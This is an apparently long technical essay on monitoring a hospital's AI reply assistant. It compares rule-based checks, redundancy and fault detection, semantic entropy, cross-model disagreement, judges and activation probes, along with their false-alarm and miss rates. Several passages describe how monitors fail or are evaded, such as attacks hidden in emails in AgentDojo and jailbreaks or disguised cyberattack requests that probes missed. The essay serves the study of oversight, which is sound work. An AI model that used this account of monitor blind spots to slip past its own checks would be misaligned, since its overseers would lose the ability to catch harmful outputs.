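The hospital's rule is slightly wrong. In the five-event trace, the assistant read the record one step late but before anyone sent the draft. If it then corrected the dose, the patient was never at risk. The hospital should probably apply the rule to sending a draft instead of writing one.

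AgentSpec's rules for code also raised false alarms. The researchers gave an agent risky instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged 333 programs, and on inspection the researchers judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for loading stored data unsafely. Because every instruction in this test was risky, the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work.

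Language models can help write rules. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) uses one to translate plain English into temporal logic and then into a working monitor. But a model can misread the requirement. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun asked OpenAI's o1 for household rules, it turned a vague instruction about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. The household rules had a precision of 95.56% but caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. o1's traffic rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while rules written by people prevented them in all eight.

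Missing events can weaken a monitor more than a poorly written rule can. Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules on AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs, some of which contain attacks hidden in material such as emails. Each rule required an approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. None of the 6,899 recordings contained an approval, so the rules flagged every risky action. They detected 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). In a quarter of the detections, the alarm came only at the final harmful step, so a monitor that checked actions after they ran would have acted too late to prevent the harm.

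Better records would help monitors check outputs against rules. In τ-bench, another collection, agents have to ask users for confirmation, and 52.5% of the runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. AgentDojo records some payees, which the transfer rule needs. On banking tasks, replacing "flag every payment" with that rule reduced the false alarm rate from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70%. These false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

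### When the basic facts are guesses

Even simple facts can be hard to extract. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by looking for keywords in their names. At first, their program treated any name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval, so it mislabelled several tools for the messaging service Slack. On 54 tool names they had labelled by hand, the keyword method had a precision of 0.90 and found 84% of the correct labels. With the rules unchanged, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26% to 43.9% across four ways of sorting the tools.

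Tool names are short and fixed, but a patient can describe chest pain in countless ways. A classifier therefore has to guess whether a statement such as "this reply gives a diagnosis" is true, and the formula treats that guess as a fact. Li and colleagues point out that the logic adds nothing if the fact is as broad as "this reply is harmful", because the classifier has already made the decision, while a fact as narrow as the presence of a certain word can be avoided by paraphrasing. They choose facts in between, such as whether the user has asked for something to be carried out and whether the assistant has given procedural detail, and they keep the evidence for each one so that a person can check it.

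To see how an error in one fact affects the verdict, suppose the assistant reads the patient's record before 15,000 of the day's 20,000 drafts. The other 5,000 are about matters such as appointments and parking, but 20 of them wrongly state a dose. Suppose also that the log of record reads has no errors, but the dose detector misses 2% of the drafts that state a dose and flags 2% of those that don't.

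The detector finds nearly all 20 real violations. It also wrongly detects a dose in 2% of the other 4,980 drafts, which produces about 100 false alarms. Roughly five of every six alarms are therefore false, even though the formula is exact and the detector is 98% accurate. The detector also makes mistakes on the remaining 15,000 drafts, but these don't change the verdict because the assistant has read the record, which already satisfies the rule.

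The detector raises more false alarms if it examines each sentence separately. With ten sentences per draft and independent errors of 2% each, the 100 false alarms would become about 910. A faulty log adds to these. If 6,000 drafts a day properly state a dose after the assistant has read the record, and the log loses 2% of those reads, the hospital gets about 120 more false alarms a day. The hospital should measure the error rate of each basic fact on its own drafts before it trusts the verdict, and take facts from logs instead of text wherever it can.

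A monitor can also test how easily a classifier's output changes when its input is reworded. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (*Towards Robust LLMs*, 2025) replace words in a sentence with similar ones, producing up to 1,000 variants, and estimate how often the classifier keeps its label. They call this probability robustness, but it is unrelated to the margins of signal temporal logic, which are also called robustness. On small networks, their estimates came within one percentage point of an exact count. For two versions of a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they found average robustness of 97.18% and 96.60%.

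A later version of the work, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, presents the method as a monitor for live systems. Whether that is practical depends on what it monitors. Levy and colleagues processed 1,821 sentences in under 36 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, three similar machines could test the hospital's dose detector on all 200,000 sentences a day. Testing the assistant itself would require up to 1,000 extra drafts for each real one, or 20 million a day. A robust label can also be wrong, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer to all 1,000 variants. Levy and colleagues didn't measure how well low robustness predicts a wrong label, so there is no detection rate or false alarm rate to weigh against the computation required.

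### Errors that break no rule

A draft can follow every written rule and still be dangerous. The assistant might read the patient's record, as the rule requires, and then double the dose. Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, where the harm came from what the agent said rather than the order of its actions.

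Most of the hospital's 200 bad drafts are probably of this kind. The dose rule is still worth having because it takes few resources to run and each alarm identifies the exact event that broke the rule. But the hospital can't assume that few violations mean few dangerous drafts.

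## Finding faults by comparing redundant measurements

A draft that doubles a patient's dose can satisfy every written rule, but it may conflict with the patient's record, a second draft or another model's answer. Fault detection relies on such conflicts. The monitor raises an alarm when a residual, the difference between a reading and its predicted value, is too large.

### From a residual to an alarm

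To set the threshold, engineers first determine how the residual behaves when nothing is wrong, either by recording it during normal operation or by calculating its distribution from the known noise of the instruments. They then choose a value that keeps false alarms to an acceptable rate.

*Advanced RAIM* gives a simple example. Two instruments measure the same position, each with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One reads 0 and the other reads 10. The best estimate of the position is their average, 5, but noise this small would almost never put the readings 10 apart. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the scaled difference is

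t = (y₂ − y₁)/√2 = 10/√2 ≈ 7.1.

If both instruments work, t follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Aviation allows 4 false alerts in a million, which sets the threshold at about 4.6. Here t is past that threshold, so the monitor declares a fault. The monitor doesn't need the true position, because it contributes equally to both readings and cancels out in the subtraction.

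When K tests share a false alarm budget P, each one gets the threshold

T = Q⁻¹(P/2K),

where Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u, and the 2 allows for differences in either direction. With ten tests, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 5.1, which makes each test slightly less sensitive.

Real satellite errors are extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. The usual remedy is to assume a normal distribution wide enough to cover the extremes, which makes the monitor overcautious. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the residual's distribution from a more realistic model of the errors. In simulations with two satellite systems, the usual method's bounds on vertical error exceeded 60 metres, while the new method's stayed below 40 metres.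 The hospital has even less reason to assume a normal distribution, so it should use the distribution of scores that its own sound drafts receive.

### Finding which measurement is wrong

Comparing two readings can reveal a fault but not which instrument has it. If a third instrument reads 11, the monitor can leave out each reading in turn and predict it from the average of the other two.

| Reading left out | Prediction from the others | Residual | Scaled residual |
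|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | −10.5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 |

Two of the residuals exceed the threshold for three tests, which is about 4.8. The reading of 0 causes both, because it also distorts the predictions for the other instruments. To isolate the fault, the monitor searches for a set of readings that agree. The other two readings differ by only 0.7 standard deviations. Any pair that includes the 0 still fails the test, so the monitor excludes the instrument that gave it.

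A satellite receiver applies the same idea when it calculates its position from all the satellites, recalculates it without the suspect ones, and checks how far the result moves. Blanch, Walter and colleagues give an example in *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* with 20 satellites, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault per approach. The receiver has to test each of the 20 satellites and all 190 pairs. It can ignore larger groups because the chance of three or more simultaneous faults is only about 1 in a billion.

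Their receiver also runs an overall test on the combined residuals. If this test fails while every individual test passes, the fault is probably one the designers did not anticipate. The receiver then withdraws its error bounds instead of choosing a satellite to exclude.

### Adaptive thresholds

Some predictions are more certain than others. If the satellites that remain after an exclusion are badly placed, the recalculated position may move several metres by chance. Blanch and colleagues therefore set the threshold for each test k as

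Tₖ = K × σₖ,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the movement expected without a fault, and the multiplier K (here not the number of tests) comes from the false alarm budget. The receiver recomputes σₖ from the satellites in view. As an illustration, if K is 5, the threshold is 10 metres when σₖ is 2 metres and 25 metres when σₖ is 5 metres. A movement of 15 metres would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

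An adaptive threshold keeps the false alarm rate steady, but it misses larger faults when the prediction is poor. The receiver accounts for this by including the threshold in its bound on the position error. If the bound exceeds the alert limit, the pilot can't use the approach. A hospital that adopts adaptive thresholds needs a similar limit on how wide they can get.

### Faults that shift every measurement together

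Suppose the true position is 0, but a shared fault adds 10 to both instruments, which read 9.9 and 10.2. The scaled difference is only 0.2, so the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers call this a common-mode fault. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the fault doesn't change the distribution of the residual.

A common-mode fault can also make the monitor exclude the wrong instrument. In the example with readings of 0, 10 and 11, the monitor excluded the instrument that read 0. If the other two instruments shared a fault, it excluded the only sound one.

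Some faults have affected several satellites at once. *Advanced RAIM* describes one in GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, where operators adjusted the clock reference in steps and left some satellites on a different reference from the rest. Yan and colleagues report that in 2002 a wrong correction for the upper atmosphere caused errors of up to 16 metres in several GPS satellites at the same time. In aviation, the defence is to compare satellite systems run by different organisations, on the assumption that they are very unlikely to fail together.

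### Asking one model the same question ten times

The easiest way to get redundant answers from a language model is to ask it again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a score. Their method has three steps:

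1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. The simplest version uses the group's share of the sampled answers.

Suppose a patient asks the hospital how often to take a tablet. Seven of ten sampled answers recommend once a day, two recommend twice a day and one recommends every other day. The semantic entropy is

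−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the score can take at most 42 values, and there may be no threshold that gives exactly the allowed false alarm rate.

Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect detection gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that measured only variation in wording. But the result depends heavily on the test. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached 0.595, while a combination of 31 signals reached 0.825.

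A reply to a patient usually makes several claims, and two sound replies may cover different points. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Checking each claim separately also shows which one is doubtful. However, a draft with ten claims would need at least 30 extra answers, or 600,000 a day for the hospital.

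### Disagreement without an error

Correct answers can also differ from one another. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the full date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

A vague question can have the same effect. If a patient who takes three drugs asks "Can I have it with food?", the model may answer about a different drug each time, and every answer could be correct for the drug it discusses. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause. A nurse who receives the alarm can't tell from the score whether the model lacks knowledge or the patient left something out.

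The hospital could use the adaptive threshold by sorting questions by type, measuring how much sound answers usually vary within each type, and allowing more variation for types where sound answers normally vary more. But a wider threshold for vague questions would miss more cases where the model answers about the wrong drug. It would be safer to have the assistant ask the patient which drug they mean.

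### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling one model ten times is like reading one thermometer ten times. The readings show how much the thermometer fluctuates, but not whether it always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, ten answers from the same model can all repeat a false belief it learned in training. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The definition almost guarantees these low figures, because self-consistent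 errors have virtually no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary.

More worryingly, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking for disagreement between samples could therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes. They tested models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, so the hospital would have to measure this share for its own assistant.

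*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That seems too optimistic if semantic entropy is the only gate. Suppose that for 60 of the hospital's 200 bad drafts a day, the assistant would repeat the error in every sample. Even if semantic entropy caught the other 140, it would miss these 60, which is three times the hospital's daily limit of 20.

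Errors can also become consistent within a single reply. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from four small models and separated the first false claim in a run from those that followed. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Once a model has written something false, it builds on that text and its confidence recovers. If a draft wrongly states that a patient has kidney disease, for example, the dietary advice that follows may be stable and fluent but still wrong. A monitor that finds one doubtful claim should therefore treat the rest of the draft as doubtful too.

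### Comparing different models

A second model may not repeat the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B were also consistent errors of Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company. If the same proportion held for the hospital's 60 repeated errors, a second model would miss about six.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of disagreement. It measures how similar a model's answers are to one another and to other models' answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suppose the hospital's assistant repeats one wrong dose, so its answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.60 to the other models' answers. Disagreement within the model is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the gap between the two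 similarities is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The total score is their sum, 0.40. The gap works like a residual, with the other models supplying the prediction.

The researchers compared ten samples from one model with ten samples from five models, two from each. On short factual questions, the combined score raised the AUROC for two older commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to a still weak 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

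Comparing models worked best when a question had one correct answer that all the models would express similarly. It worked poorly for summaries, because many different summaries can be good. Good patient replies can also differ, so the hospital should compare specific points, such as the drug, the dose and how urgently the patient needs care.

Comparisons can also take much less computing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer without writing one of its own. They record the probability that the second model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) and calculate

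CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t. This cross-model perplexity (CMP) is high when the answer would surprise the second model. If all four tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.5, it is 2. If one of them has a probability of 0.01 instead, it rises to 5.3.

The table gives the average AUROC of three checks on small models.

| Check | Extra work per answer | Multiple-choice exams | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School maths |
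|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten generated answers and comparisons of meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Second model answers the question | One generated answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Second model reads the answer (CMP) | One reading, nothing generated | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |

Using semantic entropy on whole drafts would require the hospital to generate 200,000 extra drafts a day. Using a second model's answers would require 20,000, and reading the existing drafts would require none. A second model's answer seems to offer the best tradeoff here, since it beat semantic entropy on three of the four tests with about a tenth of the generated text. However, the second model was more accurate than the first in all the pairs behind these averages. A hospital with access to a clearly better model should probably use it to write the drafts.

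When two models had almost the same accuracy on trivia, CMP fell to an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the first model's own uncertainty about its wording gave an AUROC of 0.847 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. CMP can also penalise a correct answer because the second model would have phrased it differently.

### Errors that several models share

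Different companies train their models on overlapping data, so their errors may have common causes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

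The 60% is consistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started with one model's errors, many of which the other model may have answered correctly. The lower figure is closer to what the hospital needs, but it comes from a single pair of models.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

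n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such case. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

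*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

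Partly dependent models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models chose among 12 candidate answers written by one strong model. Their consensus beat the strong model's own most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Because the models shared some errors, consensus could not reduce the error rate below a certain level. The hospital can use disagreement between models as a reason to check a draft, but it should not count agreement among nine models as nine independent confirmations.

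### Comparing a reply with the record

The patient's record is a better source of redundancy for many of the hospital's errors, because pharmacists and doctors wrote it independently of the model. If the record lists 50 mg and the draft recommends 100 mg, the comparison shows a mismatch even if the assistant would repeat the mistake in every sample. It also isolates the fault to a particular sentence.

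A simple program can compare doses, but a language model has to judge whether the document supports other statements, contradicts them or does neither. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that this check inherits the judging model's errors and requires considerable extra computation. Those errors may include many false alarms. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, wrongly reported contradictions made up 51% of the mistakes on items where every judge was wrong.

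The hospital also has to decide what the monitor should do when the record neither supports nor contradicts a statement. It could reasonably require support for statements about drugs, doses, test results and diagnoses, and flag other sentences only if they contradict the record or an approved medical guide. If the monitor flagged every unsupported sentence, nurses would get too many alarms about sentences like "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell", which need no source. But if it flagged only contradictions, it could miss an invented drug interaction that the record doesn't mention.

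This check also has a common-mode fault. The assistant usually reads the record before it writes, so if someone entered the wrong dose, the draft will repeat it and the comparison will find no disagreement. For high-risk drugs, the hospital could also compare the draft with the pharmacy's dispensing log, as long as the pharmacy doesn't copy its doses from the same record.

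## Scoring a single response for trustworthiness

Comparing a draft with the patient's record works only for statements the record covers. If the assistant recommends a clinic that doesn't exist, there may be nothing to compare it with. The monitor then needs a score it can compute from the message and a single draft, without sampling the same model again.

### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities yield several scores. Perplexity, used earlier with a second model's probabilities, also works with the model's own. Entropy is high when many next tokens seem plausible. Another score is the lowest probability in a passage, which Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found more informative than other ways of summarising a reasoning step. An average can hide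 one doubtful token. If a sentence has eight tokens, and the model gave the dose a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the average is 0.90 while the minimum is 0.3.

The model already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation and is available during generation. But the hospital needs a supplier that returns the probabilities.

Scores such as entropy are limited because they measure uncertainty about the next word. A model may be uncertain between "tablet" and "pill", which doesn't matter, and then give a wrong dose high probability. The problem is worse in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various scores pick out invented names, dates and citations. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions but only 0.65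 on long answers to medical prompts.

### The model's stated confidence

The monitor can also prompt the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This takes one short question and no special access, but the model has to produce the answer first.

The usual measure of such statements is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25, while one that always states 99% but is right only 70% of the time scores 0.29, which is worse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline.

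Small models are even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score. Better information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match, which substantially reduced calibration error. But an operator who can read the internal estimate could use it as the score without asking the model for its confidence.

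A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The October figures, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

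These percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's own page, defines the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The error rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% error rate applies to the other 42%, and it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it was wrong on about 17% of all questions, not 50%.

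Carbon also answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon. But it guessed more often, so it answered 5% of all questions wrong, up from about 2% for Argon. After an upgrade, the hospital could likewise get more good drafts and more bad ones. The benchmark can't predict the hospital's own error rate, since patients mostly ask easier questions. Still, the hospital should test how often a candidate model guesses when answering the hospital's own messages, because an admission of ignorance is much easier to handle than an invented answer.

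### Verifiers and judges

A verifier reads the message and the draft and returns a score, such as the probability that the draft is unsafe. Some verifiers are trained for one task, while others, called judges, are general language models that follow written instructions. Either kind needs only the text, so it works with any supplier's model, and it can also read the patient's record. Checking a draft takes one reading by a second model, or many more if the verifier has to check the text as the assistant writes it.

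A verifier works best on the task it was built for. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, a verifier trained to spot harmful tokens caught nearly all the harmful answers in a matching dataset. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, never reached a detection rate of 80% on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. The datasets differ, so training may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a hospital has reason not to rely on a general safety classifier to recognise a dangerous drug dose.

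Judges that check facts make many mistakes. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search as a judge to label invented details, and it agreed with a person on 84% of 50 items. In a second audit, they planted errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The judge found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If a judge had those rates on whole drafts, the hospital would catch 161 of its 200 bad drafts a day and get about 3,130 false alarms, so only one alarm in 20 would be right.

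A larger judge isn't necessarily better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short attack requests, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6%. Pro was more lenient in general, and flagged half as many harmless questions about security. Because these judges gave a verdict instead of a score, the researchers had no threshold to adjust. They tried eight other prompts without significant improvement.

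### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a model produces a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. To train the probe, researchers collect tokens labelled as sound or invented and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

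A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model does. However, the hospital can use a probe only if it runs the model itself or the supplier runs the probe for it.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five open models. They counted an invented detail as found if any of its tokens scored high, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The probes were not trained on the medical prompts. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate.

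| Score | Medical answers: AUROC | Detection rate | Trivia: AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.65 | 24% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

Adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve the probe but also change what the model writes, so the hospital would be altering its assistant in order to monitor it. The researchers could keep this change very small by penalising it during training, with slightly worse detection.

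*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. In every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters, scores based on output confidence detected errors better than probes did. The kind of text may explain the difference. In Obeso and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, entropy slightly beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92) but did much worse on medical answers. Probes therefore seem to have the advantage on long answers, but they need suitable training. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long ones.

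Both papers report that probes are fast. *Detection Without Correction* found a usable signal before the model had written its first word. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes another activation-based detector, whose score crossed its threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. The detector had a precision of 71.8% and found 68.4% of the invented text. These figures count tokens, as is usual in this research, so the hospital can't use them to work out how many drafts the detector would flag.

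Stopping a model as soon as a probe scores any token too high can discard correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues tested this, the model gave meaningfully fewer invented answers but also lost about half of its correct ones. They consider their probes too unreliable for production.

A more basic problem for the hospital is that these probes detect invented things, and many errors combine real things wrongly. If a draft doubles a dose from 50 mg to 100 mg, the drug is real and a 100 mg tablet may exist too. Obeso and colleagues didn't design their probes to find relational errors like this, or contradictions of a source such as the patient's record. The probes did detect wrong answers to maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the linear version in the table, so they may detect some broader sign of error. That should be tested before anyone relies on it for heart drugs.

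A hospital whose supplier doesn't share activations has one other option, which is to run finished drafts through an open model and probe that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model also worked on text written by another, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Each draft would need one pass through the open model, which takes about as much compute as a verifier of the same size.

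### From many token scores to one

A draft of 400 tokens has 400 probe scores, but the monitor has to make one decision. If sⱼ is the score of token j, the three basic ways to pool n scores are

- mean: (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- maximum: the largest sⱼ
- window maximum: the largest average over any w consecutive tokens.

Suppose sound tokens have a raw score (the sum before σ) of −2. One 400-token draft contains a dangerous sentence whose ten tokens each score 4. Another draft is entirely sound but contains one odd abbreviation that scores 5.

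| Pooling | Dangerous draft | Sound draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.85 | −1.98 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| Window maximum, 10 tokens | 4 | −1.3 |

The mean barely separates the drafts, and in a longer draft the difference would shrink further. The maximum puts them in the wrong order. Only the window maximum clearly separates them, because it requires several high scores close together. The best window length depends on how long errors tend to be, since a ten-token window could hide a single wrong digit.

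### Longer inputs in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling at a much larger scale. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitored only what users sent, not the model's answers.

The training data contained short harmless traffic, harmless questions about security, and attack requests, some of them spread over several turns. The researchers set thresholds on separate short traffic and short attacks, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The test data covered all these types with new prompts and added four types absent from training: long harmless inputs, long inputs containing an attack, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safety training), and attacks that another model had disguised. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long harmless inputs averaged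 more than 900,000, mostly computer code, and the long attacks were built similarly.

| Monitor | False alarms, short traffic | False alarms, long traffic | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
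| Attention probe, window maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The mean-pooled probe looked acceptable on short inputs but missed almost every attack in long ones, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the maximum of a running average fixed this but flagged about one in seven long harmless inputs and three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it also failed on long inputs. Combining it with a ten-token window cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training examples, but raised its false alarm rate on long traffic from 0.0% to 1.2%. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about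 as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The window probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the disguised ones. The error bars are wide, and the researchers found no method that was best on every type of input. Their work nevertheless informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

A probe that reads only the hospital's drafts avoids most of this problem because the drafts are short. A probe that also reads the patient's message and record is still exposed to it, because a record can run to hundreds of pages. The hospital should test any monitor separately on its longest inputs, since an average over all traffic would hide a failure like the one in the first row of the table.

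### Inputs unlike the calibration data

Every score so far is less dependable on messages unlike those used to train and calibrate the monitor. A separate test can look for such messages. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use a method called conformal anomaly detection. It gives each message a strangeness score and compares it with the scores of n calibration messages:

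p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of the 999 calibration messages are at least as strange as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is below 1% flags at most 1% of ordinary messages on average, provided they come from the same source as the calibration set. For the hospital, this means up to 200 alarms a day.

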